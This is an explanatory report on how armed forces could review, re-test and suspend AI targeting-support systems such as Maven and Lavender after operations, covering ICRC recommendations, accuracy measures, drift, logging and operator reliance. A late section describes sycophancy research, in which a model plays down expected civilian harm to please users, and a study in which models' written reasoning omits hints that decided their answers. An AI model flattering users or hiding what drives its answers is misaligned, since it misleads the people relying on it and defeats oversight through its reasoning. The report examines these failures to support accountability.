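# Reviewing and Suspending Military AI Decision-Support Systems After Operations

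## What AI decision-support systems do and how operations are reviewed

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses data to give people analyses, predictions or recommendations. Armed forces use these systems to manage supply and maintenance, and to help decide which buildings, vehicles or people to attack, in what order and with which weapon. A person still approves the attack. If the software is wrong and the person approves the attack, civilians may die, and the error may stay hidden unless someone looks for it afterwards.

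The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation with a mandate from states, under the Geneva Conventions, to protect and assist people in armed conflict. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, contains sixteen recommendations on AI decision-support systems. Under recommendations 6 and 16, armed forces and developers should review a system's performance once it has been in use, test it again if it performed worse than expected, and stop using it if something is wrong.

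### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) processes data to help a person make a decision, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. According to Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something prevents it, while the same mistake by an AI-DSS leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. A review of a mistaken strike involving an AI-DSS therefore has to explain both why the software was wrong and why the person acted on its output.

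The same system can be a decision-support system in one mode and an autonomous weapon in another. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which category a system belongs to. Reviewers therefore need to know which mode the crew chose during the operation.

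Decision-support systems also differ in what they produce, which *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts into description, prediction and prescription. Descriptive software might label a shape in a drone video as a lorry. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, reportedly made predictions, using phone records to score people in Pakistan on how likely they were to be couriers for terrorist organisations. Prescriptive software might rank the available aircraft for a strike. The distinction matters for review because some outputs are harder to check than others. Someone can compare the label with the actual vehicle. A score for membership of an armed group is much harder to confirm, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University warned in April 2025 that accurate models and directly observed data are lacking for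 predictions about human interactions. For a recommended aircraft, there may be no single right answer to check against.

### From data to strike

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places four basic duties on those who plan and decide attacks. Distinction requires them to tell military objectives and combatants from civilian objects and civilians, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Constant care requires them to take care to spare civilians throughout military operations. The ICRC stresses that people must fulfil these duties and cannot leave them to software.

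Military doctrines divide targeting in various ways, which Blanchard and Bruun condense into four phases: setting goals, identifying and developing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Suppose a commander sets the goal of cutting an enemy's supply of rockets. An AI-DSS uses drone video, phone signals and a map to pick out a warehouse on the edge of a town, because lorries visit it at night, much as they visited rocket stores found earlier. It nominates the warehouse as a target and ranks it fourth on a list of sixty.

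A decision-support system's output depends on its data, so good software can still produce a bad target nomination from an old map. A preliminary US assessment of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, pointed to maps that did not show the building's civilian use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

An analyst then has to verify the nomination. In the ICRC's view, the software's output must never be the sole basis for a legal assessment, so the analyst should compare it with any other intelligence reasonably available, such as a recent satellite image or a report from a source in the town. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it, makes this harder. The ICRC notes that the bias is particularly strong under pressure.

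The next step is to estimate civilian harm, based on who lives and works near the warehouse, when the street is empty, and what each available weapon would do to the houses next door. Some states have computerised this estimate too, and their commanders use it as one source of information when they judge proportionality. A wrong nomination can make that judgement wrong even if the casualty estimate is accurate. If the warehouse holds flour for the town's bakeries, destroying it may bring no military advantage to weigh against the deaths.

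The commander approves, an aircraft strikes, and drone footage shows a collapsed roof. In the assessment phase, analysts estimate the damage, and Blanchard and Bruun note that AI can assist here too. That creates a risk of circularity. If the analysts wrongly log the building as a destroyed rocket store and developers later train the software on that log, the error will make similar nominations look better founded than they are.

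In practice, the phases of targeting overlap and run backwards. Several systems may also feed into one another in what militaries call a "kill web", which Nadibaidze and colleagues describe as a complex network of sensors, hardware, data and software. The ICRC warns that an error in one system can spread through the whole process. A reviewer who concludes that the tool was wrong may still have to identify which part of it caused the error.

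### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the main American example, is a software platform that combines most of these steps on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage by computer because analysts had far more video than they could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industrial partner.

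*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the system is used to find and strike targets. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box. A user selects one, compares the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches its effects. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let users ask questions about the data in ordinary language and help them develop courses of action. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the system publicly in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes him describing the first step as "left click, right click, left click".

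The gain in speed is large. CSET reported in 2026 that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with a team of 20 what had taken 2,000 people in 2003. According to CSIS, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. At a conference covered by Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Stanley later put the total for the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Another official there said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. The growth has continued since. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that from 1 October the Marine Corps made accounts available to authorised personnel at every echelon of the units covered.

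People disagree about how much human judgement remains at this pace. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. The journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on Project Maven, accepts that the military keeps a commander in charge of the final decision, but argues that the process leading up to it now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check. GZERO Media (2026) reported her figures of about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models and 5,000 after. These positions are compatible, because a commander can make every final decision and still have very little means of questioning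 the recommendation.

The public figures count output, so they can't establish how accurate the systems are. Thirteen thousand struck targets might include very few mistakes or a great many. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but the evidence it cites is about speed and staffing. The closest to a public statement on accuracy came from Frank Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which built computer-vision models for Maven. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote his claim that the models matched or exceeded human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Even if he is right, the claim covers only part of the problem, because a model can detect a building perfectly without establishing whether it is a barracks or a school.

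In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven permanent. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) describes a 9 March memo in which Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make the system a "program of record" by the end of September, with its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and decision-makers.) Feinberg wrote that the new status would bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. It will probably also make Maven harder to switch off. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command already uses it. A force that has replaced large targeting staffs with small ones cannot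 quickly rebuild the large ones.

### Five kinds of inquiry

Tests before deployment cannot show that such a system will keep working. According to the ICRC, each side in a war keeps changing its behaviour to surprise the other, so the data developers used to train a model can soon stop resembling the battlefield, and the model's outputs may become unreliable. Evidence from operations is therefore also needed. Armed forces have several procedures that could supply it, each designed for a different purpose.

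| Inquiry | Main question | Usual output |
|---|---|---|
| Battle damage assessment | What did the strike do to its intended target? | An estimate of damage, and advice on whether to strike again |
| After-action review | What worked, what failed and why? | Lessons, and changes to training, procedures or equipment |
| Civilian harm assessment | Did the operation kill or injure civilians or damage civilian objects? | A finding on deaths, injuries and damage |
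| Disciplinary or criminal investigation | Did someone break a rule or commit a crime? | A sanction, a charge or a decision to take no action |
| Legal review | Can the state lawfully use this weapon, means or method of warfare? | A legal opinion that permits, limits or bars its use |

Suppose that the warehouse held flour and that four workers died in it. The battle damage assessment records a destroyed target, so a force that used this record to measure reliability would count the strike as a success for the software. A civilian harm assessment could establish the four deaths without anyone asking how the warehouse got on the list. A disciplinary investigation would look at the analyst. If the procedures allowed a 30-second check and the analyst spent 30 seconds, the investigation might properly end with no finding against anyone, but that would not make the software more reliable. The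 legal review took place before the army adopted the system and covered what the system was designed to do.

The after-action review is therefore the natural place to ask why the software ranked a flour store fourth and why nobody noticed. It is also the only one of the five likely to identify a near miss, an error that someone caught or that by luck caused no harm. If the analyst had spotted the flour and rejected the target, the software would still have been just as wrong, but there would have been no damage to assess, no dead to count and nobody to discipline.

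These reviews need records. In April 2025, CSET advised units to appoint a "responsible AI officer" to document flaws in the system and mistakes by its users, much as the services already report mishaps. It also advised the military to certify units regularly for as long as they use an AI-DSS.

### The ICRC's recommendations 6 and 16

In Recommendation 16, the ICRC says that users, a term it uses to include the commanders who order a system's use, should conduct "timely and objective" after-action reviews of cases in which they used an AI-DSS. These reviews should examine whether the tool functioned as intended and produced reliable output in that context, how operators interacted with it and responded to its output, and how its use affected civilians, civilian objects and the natural environment. They should also examine how the tool affected the user's ability to comply with IHL, which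 is relevant to all three of these areas.

Beyond the lessons learned from reviews, the recommendation calls for a process to suspend or discontinue use of a system when a review, or anything else, reveals issues "affecting reliability, compliance, or safety". The system should not be used again until someone has resolved the issues by modifying, re-testing and re-reviewing it.

Under Recommendation 6, developers should re-test an AI-DSS whenever its intended use changes or someone modifies it in a way that alters its function or effects. They should also re-test it when after-action reviews, battle damage assessments or lessons from actual use indicate that its outcomes "do not meet expectations". They should record the limits of their testing and tell users about them, including when they have tested a system only in simulation.

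Maven is a current example of how the rule on modification could apply. Its language-model functions have run on Anthropic's model Claude. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to CSIS, this requires vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Palantir's chief executive has said that the company's products will probably work with other models in future. Replacing the language model could change which patterns Maven reports and which courses of action it proposes. On a natural reading, recommendation 6 calls for a re-test after such a change, even if the interface stays the same.

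Both texts leave much unspecified. The ICRC does not say how serious an "issue" must be, whose expectations count, or who has the authority to order the stop. The listed remedies also suit software faults better than poor working habits. If the flour store passed review because analysts had half a minute for each target, modifying the model may do little, and the remedy would be staffing, training or a slower pace. Elsewhere in the same document, the ICRC does recommend training against automation bias and, in some cases, deliberately slowing decisions.

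Recommendations 6 and 16 are not law. The ICRC calls the whole set preliminary and non-exhaustive, and these two use "should" throughout. Recommendation 7 is worded more strongly, saying that states "must" include an AI-DSS in legal reviews where it forms part of a weapon system or of the process for using one. There the ICRC relies on an existing treaty rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A separate legal question is whether the duties of precaution and constant care already oblige a force to suspend a tool it knows to be faulty. States were still discussing military AI in informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) made recommendations for those exchanges.

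## Judging whether the tool's outputs were reliable

Under recommendation 16, reviewers should establish whether a tool produced reliable output in the context in which the force used it. Reliability here means how often the outputs were right for one task, in one place, over one period. A test score measures how often the outputs were right for the images or records in the test, so it applies to an operation only if the operation's data resemble them.

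Reviewers have to define a correct output before they can count how many the tool produced. If a tool nominates a warehouse as a rocket store, the nomination could count as correct if there is a warehouse at those coordinates, if an armed force was using it, or if attacking it was lawful. The first standard is too easy to meet, because a warehouse full of flour would pass. Lawfulness is too broad, because it includes proportionality, which people have to judge. Actual military use on the date of the output is the most useful standard for judging software, and the examples below use it.

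### Precision, recall and calibration

Precision is the share of the tool's flags that are correct. Recall is the share of the real military sites that the tool flags. A tool that flagged every building in a town would have perfect recall but very low precision.

Suppose a tool scans 10,000 structures in a district, and armed forces are using 200 of them. The tool finds 90% of the military sites and correctly clears 95% of the civilian ones.

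| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Civilian | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 90% of the military structures (its recall), but only 180 of the 670 structures it flags are military, a precision of 27%. It wrongly flags 5% of civilian structures, but these outnumber military structures 49 to 1, so the false flags outnumber the correct ones. Overall accuracy, the share of all 10,000 structures that the tool sorts correctly, is misleading here because so few structures are military. The tool scores 94.9%, while one that flagged nothing would score 98%.

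The general formula is precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of structures that are military, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of civilian structures that the tool wrongly flags. Here *p* is 0.02, *r* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.05. If the developer had tested the same tool on images, half of which showed military sites, precision would have been about 95%. In a district with 20 military sites among 10,000 structures, it would be about 3.5%. A precision figure from a test is therefore of little use to a reviewer who does not know how common military sites were in the test and in the operation.

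Whether 27% is acceptable depends on how people use the list. It could be very useful for choosing where to look more closely with a drone, since it cuts 10,000 structures to 670 and keeps most of the military sites, but using it to choose what to bomb would be a disaster. Project Maven's early use in Somalia was somewhat similar. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the early detections were wrong more than half the time. Yet during one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

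A tool is well calibrated if the confidence figures it displays match how often it is right. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report the ICRC commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, gives the example of an output with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank. If the tool is well calibrated, about 85% of the outputs with that figure will turn out to be right. Reviewers can check this by grouping outputs by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. If 200 outputs carried a figure between 80% and 90% and only 110 were right, the tool was overconfident, and commanders who relied on those figures underestimated the risk of error.

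Some scores that look like probabilities are only rankings. The Israeli system Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, according to *‘Lavender’* (2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. A rating of 80 can't be assumed to mean an 80% chance unless someone has checked that about 80% of people with that rating are militants.

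### Why strikes give biased evidence

Reviewers start with the tool's flags, the decisions people made, and whatever anyone happened to examine afterwards, which is mostly the places that were hit. They don't have a table like the one above at that point.

Suppose analysts reject 470 of the 670 flags and commanders strike the other 200, of which 150 are military and 50 civilian. A review of the struck sites would find that 75% were military. That figure reflects the combined work of the software and the analysts, since the software's own precision was 27%. If the operation sped up and the analysts rejected fewer flags, the 75% would fall even if the software stayed the same. Judging the tool by itself requires investigating a sample of the rejected flags too, but few forces have an obvious reason to use drone hours on buildings they have already decided not to strike.

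The 20 missed sites are even harder to find because they are among 9,330 cleared structures. A random sample of 200 cleared structures would contain none of them about two times out of three. Reviewers would do better to list the military sites discovered without the tool's help, through ground patrols, captured documents or rockets fired from them, and then check how many the tool had flagged. This method is biased towards sites that fired something, but it gives some estimate of recall, which strike records alone do not.

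Even after a strike, reviewers may never learn whether the site was military. A large secondary explosion suggests stored munitions, but many military buildings contain nothing that explodes, and a collapsed roof looks much the same whether the building held rockets or flour. Reviewers also cannot inspect the site if the enemy still holds the area. They should therefore keep "unknown" as a separate category and report the share of strikes that hit military sites as a range. If they confirm 90 of the 200 struck sites as military and 30 as civilian but cannot settle the other 80, the share is between 45% and 85%. Counting the unknown sites as military would produce the 85% figure without evidence for it.

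If developers train the software on unchecked labels, such as the one recording a flour store as a destroyed rocket store, those labels also distort later outputs. In *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, Bode and Bhila (2024) see review after use as the stage when people could break this feedback loop.

A rising success rate can also mislead. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that developers may accidentally reward a system for prioritizing easily confirmed, low-value targets over important ones. The share of confirmed hits would then rise while the tool became less useful. This is a good reason to report precision by type of target.

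### Drift, deception and linked systems

Drift is a decline in a model's performance as conditions move away from those in its training data, and it can happen without any change to the software. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes how models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the COVID pandemic changed people's habits. The paper also notes that a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different.

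In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, an interview for the Carnegie Endowment (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes drift in Maven's algorithms during the early weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. The American team gathered more satellite images, called the technology companies and had the models retrained overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The models then began to find things. The episode suggests that a force can sometimes repair drift quickly once it notices the problem, though snow and tanks made the problem easy to notice in this case.

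Drift in data about people is harder to see. A book by the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 describes how to build a "target machine", which +972 Magazine compares to Lavender. The book lists frequent changes of address and mobile phone among the features that could raise a person's score. In peacetime these changes might suggest that someone is hiding, but they become common among civilians once a war has driven families from their homes. One of the magazine's sources said that Palestinians were changing phones all the time. If a system kept the old weights for these features, the scores of people who had only fled the fighting would rise.

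To find drift, reviewers have to break results down by week, place and type of target. Suppose a tool produces the same number of outputs every day and is right 80% of the time for thirty days, then 40% of the time for the next ten. Its average is 70%, and a reviewer who reports only the average will recommend keeping a tool that is now wrong more often than right. Some warning signs appear before anyone has checked any targets. If a tool that used to flag 7% of structures suddenly flags 15%, either the enemy has moved into the area or the tool has gone wrong.

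Enemies also cause errors on purpose. Decoys lower precision and camouflage lowers recall, so reviewers who examine only struck sites may find the plywood launchers but never learn about the real ones under netting. The ICRC adds that adversaries can manipulate a machine-learning model's inputs in ways that its operators often cannot detect. Reviewers need outside evidence to identify a good decoy, because the logged image of it is genuine. Mistaking a decoy for a real target still counts as an error, even if the decoy would have fooled an experienced analyst, because the review assesses how the tool performed against this enemy. Reviewers can show analysts the same image to compare their judgments with the tool's output.

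When systems are linked, an early error can look well supported because later steps seem to confirm it. An officer quoted by +972 Magazine described a common source of error, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or a random man. If one system ties the phone to the militant and the next tracks it to a house, the tracking can be accurate and still lead to the wrong family. Even without false confirmation, moderate error rates add up. If three steps are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. Reviewers therefore need to score the whole chain as well as each step.

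### Correct computation on outdated data

The school in Minab shows how old an error in the data can be. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the building had been inside the compound's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A 2012 record that placed the building within a military compound would have been correct at the time but out of date once the wall went up.

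Suppose a tool applies its rules correctly to such a record and nominates the building. People disagree about whether the tool has failed.

One answer is that the tool has not failed. It worked as its developers designed it to, and with a current map it would have ruled out the school as a target. On this view, the fault lies with whoever maintains the database. This answer is useful in practice because it directs the repair to the outdated record, which would remain if the model were retrained or replaced with a competitor's product.

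The other answer is that users receive a nomination rather than a computation by itself, and the nomination was wrong. Recommendation 16 concerns reliable output in context, and the data help produce that output. The tool's design may also be at fault. If it shows a fourteen-year-old record in the same way as yesterday's, the analyst isn't shown the one fact that might have made them hesitate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list outdated data among the problems that can pass directly from a decision-support system into decisions on the use of force.

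A review should count every wrong nomination in the tool's error rate, whatever its origin, to measure reliability. It should record the cause separately, in this case old data, to help reviewers choose a remedy. If errors caused by old data were left out of the rate, a force could report that its software was excellent while the tool kept nominating schools as targets. If the screen clearly warned users that the record was old, the output was still wrong, but reviewers would have more reason to ask why people acted on it.

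### What a log must contain

Reviewers can do this only if the force has kept the right records. To reconstruct an output months later, they need at least the following.

| Record | What reviewers can establish with it |
|---|---|
| Every input, with the dates when someone collected it and last verified it | Whether the data were old, missing or forged |
| The exact model and software version, with an archived copy | Whether a re-run gives the same output, and whether errors began with an update |
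| Settings, including the score needed for a flag | Whether someone had lowered the bar |
| Prompts, full replies and any documents the model retrieved | Whether the wording of the question shaped the answer |
| The item's score and rank, and the rest of the list | How strongly the tool recommended it, and over what |
| Warnings, dates and confidence figures as they appeared on screen | What the user could have known |
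| Outputs received from other systems | Where in the chain the first error arose |
| Rejected flags and cleared items | Precision and recall for the tool itself, apart from the strikes |

The archived copy of the model is easy to overlook. When engineers retrain a model overnight, as they did for Ukraine, the version that produced one day's nominations may no longer exist the next day, and a re-run would test the new version instead. The inputs are hard to archive because there are so many of them. Manson put the latest public count of data feeds into the Maven Smart System at about 179. A force may not be able to keep a separate copy of every input for each output, but it can store each feed once, with timestamps, and have the log point to the relevant portion.

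Reviewers need a record of what analysts saw on screen as much as a record of what the system held. A database may contain a verification date that analysts never saw because it was three clicks away. If reviewers had only a log of the database, the analysts would look careless.

Reviewers can use logs to establish what the tool did, but they need evidence from outside the system to establish what was in the warehouse.

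### What changes with language models

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury. According to Bateman and Manson, the language models sped up the work that leads to a decision rather than finding targets in images. Their role is likely to grow. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on software agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) meant to produce options during an operation.

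Reviewers can still apply precision and recall to written summaries, with some work. Suppose a language model condenses forty intelligence reports about the warehouse into twelve statements. Reviewers can compare each statement with the reports and mark it as supported, contradicted or not found. The share supported is a kind of precision. To assess recall, they must also check what the summary left out. If all twelve statements are true but the summary omits the one report of bakers collecting flour every morning, its precision would be 100%, but relying on it could get four workers killed.

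It is harder to say which task the tool was supposed to perform reliably. Probasco and colleagues describe early products that vendors presented as something like an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to an uncrewed vehicle. They expect operators to use such systems for untested tasks. A review should therefore begin by sorting the prompts by task, because a good record on summaries is not evidence that the tool nominates targets reliably.

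The wording of a prompt can also affect how reliable the output is. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give users the answer they seem to want. Their example is a system that plays down expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. They say that researchers have observed such failures in experiments and that they could plausibly occur in military use, but this is not evidence that they have. An analyst who asked "what shows that this is a rocket store?" may have received a different answer from one who asked what the building was used for. Reviewers can test for this by asking the question again in neutral words. They should do so several times, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. The log has to include the original reply because a rerun may not reproduce it.

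Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Reviewers can't rely on that text to explain the output, because it can be plausible and still leave out what decided the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints about the answer into test questions, selected the cases in which a model had used the hint, and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These percentages should not be applied to a targeting system, because newer models have replaced both and the questions were not military.

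Rosen and Anderson-Samways want armed forces to preserve readable reasoning traces, and suggest that the Pentagon could make "faithful" traces a condition of purchase. Preserving traces is sensible because they can point reviewers to a document or an assumption worth checking. Requiring faithfulness in a contract is harder, because someone would have to measure it. Reviewers can learn more about an individual output by changing the inputs and running the model again. If a trace cites lorries visiting a warehouse at night, reviewers can delete the lorry records and rerun the model several times. If it still nominates the warehouse every time, the lorry records were not necessary to the result.

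### Published accuracy figures for Maven

Very few accuracy figures for military systems are public, and the best known are dated. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Bloomberg reported these figures in 2024, as summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. According to the article, the training data emphasised deserts, and the success rate dropped in other surroundings.

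A single percentage like this does not separate false alarms from misses. It also does not show how well analysts perform when they use the software, as they do in armed forces. Analysts and software that make different mistakes might together do better than 84%, or they might do worse if the analysts defer to the software. The test also measured only whether objects were recognized, not whether anyone could tell what they were being used for.

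In May 2024 Frank Whitworth claimed that the models matched or exceeded human performance. This may not contradict the 60%, since he could have been talking about newer models or easier tasks, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the test behind the claim. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said the same year that the United States had relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria and that people had double-checked its recommendations. The number of recommendations those checks rejected would have been better evidence of reliability than the number of strikes.

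No comparable test result for the 2026 version of Maven appears to be public, partly because of secrecy. Kraus notes that the project has for years been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 history of how the XVIII Airborne Corps and its contractors developed the system, leaves out details of the system and its use because it is still in operation. Armed forces have a fair reason to hide a tool's weak points from an enemy who would exploit them, but that reason does not apply to reviewers with a security clearance, who could see the figures without their being made public.

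### The 10% error rate reported for Lavender

Lavender's accuracy figure has a clearer origin. According to +972 Magazine, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by the system and found that it was 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists. John's CNN report on the investigation, *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza*, gives the same 10% error rate and notes that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) did not dispute the tool's existence. The IDF rejects the magazine's account and denies using AI to incriminate people. It says that such systems are auxiliary tools and that an analyst must independently verify each target.

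If the account is accurate, the sampling method was better in one respect than a review of strikes, because a random sample of the people the system selected includes those who were not attacked. It measured precision but could not measure recall, because the checkers did not look at people the system had not selected.

The 90% figure also applies only to the selection threshold in use when the sample was checked. One officer said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the system began to mark civil defence workers and police officers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly. Lowering a threshold normally brings in more wrong names. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. About 3,700 of them would have been errors at a 10% error rate, but the sample does not show that the rate was still 10% by then.

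The definition of a correct answer is a bigger problem than the threshold. Checkers reportedly tested the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. Someone can be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing, and under IHL civil servants and civil defence workers are normally civilians. A source who worked with the data science team said that, because the term "Hamas operative" was used loosely, the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the checkers used the term as loosely, they would have counted some civilians as correct results, and the true error rate would have been above 10%.

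The figure also excludes the chance of errors elsewhere in the targeting process, such as the phone having changed hands or the man being out when the bomb fell. It does not count the relatives and neighbours who died in the same building, because the system had never made a prediction about them.

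## Judging how operators responded to the tool

Under recommendation 16, reviewers also examine how operators interacted with a tool and responded to its output. The standard is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An analyst who follows wrong advice may help to kill four people in a flour store. Rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion, can also lead to deaths, for example if an analyst throws out a correct nomination and a real rocket store stays in use.

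### Bias, time and information

An analyst who approved a wrong target did not necessarily show automation bias. Reviewers have to find out what contrary information was available and whether the analyst had time to look at it. In the flour warehouse example, if the file held a source's report of bakers collecting flour, and the analyst had ten free minutes but approved the target on its score alone, automation bias is a fair explanation. If the analyst had the same report but only 30 seconds, the pace of work explains the mistake better. If there was no such report and the satellite images showed only a roof, a careful analyst with a whole afternoon would probably have approved the target too.

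Operators may also rely too much on a tool because they were told to. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that standard procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would attribute the result to decisions high up in the organisation rather than to a biased operator. Retraining an analyst who had followed such an instruction would not correct the procedure.

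Automation bias can also lead people to do nothing, which psychologists call an error of omission. For example, if the software normally displays a warning when a target is near a school, an analyst who sees no warning may not check the map. Reviewers will struggle to find these errors because logs don't record checks that analysts didn't think to make.

### Approval rate and catch rate

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Operators reject 30, of which 20 are wrong.

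| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 890 | 10 | 900 |
| Wrong recommendations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

Operators approve 970 of the tool's 1,000 recommendations, an approval rate of 97%. They reject 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 20%. They approve the other 80, so human checking lowers the error rate only from 10% of recommendations to 8.2% of approved targets.

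A high approval rate proves very little by itself. The rate would also be 97% if the tool had made only 30 wrong recommendations and the operators had caught them all, or if they had rejected 30 recommendations at random and caught about three of the 100 errors. The operators in the table did much better than chance, since two-thirds of the recommendations they rejected were wrong. Perhaps they could recognise a bad recommendation when they examined it closely, but didn't examine enough of them that way.

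Reviewers shouldn't use the catch rate alone either. Operators who rejected every recommendation would have a catch rate of 100%, but the tool would be useless to them. Reviewers should also look at the share of correct recommendations that operators rejected, here 10 out of 900, or 1.1%.

The bigger difficulty is that after a real operation nobody knows how many recommendations were wrong, so a force that discovers fewer of its own mistakes will report a higher catch rate. If operators caught 20 of 100 wrong recommendations and approved the other 80, but reviewers learn about only 20 of those 80, the reviewers will count 40 wrong recommendations and report a catch rate of 50% instead of 20%.

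### Experiments with known errors

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which advice is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

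People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. If soldiers are similar, a brief introductory course could make them rely more on a tool without improving their judgement of it, although the study compared different people and did not train anyone. The rate also varied with skill at the task, from 18% among participants who got every practice round right to more than 25% among those who got none right.

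The curve measures reliance rather than mistakes, because it includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Its upper end also depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI knowledge correctly.

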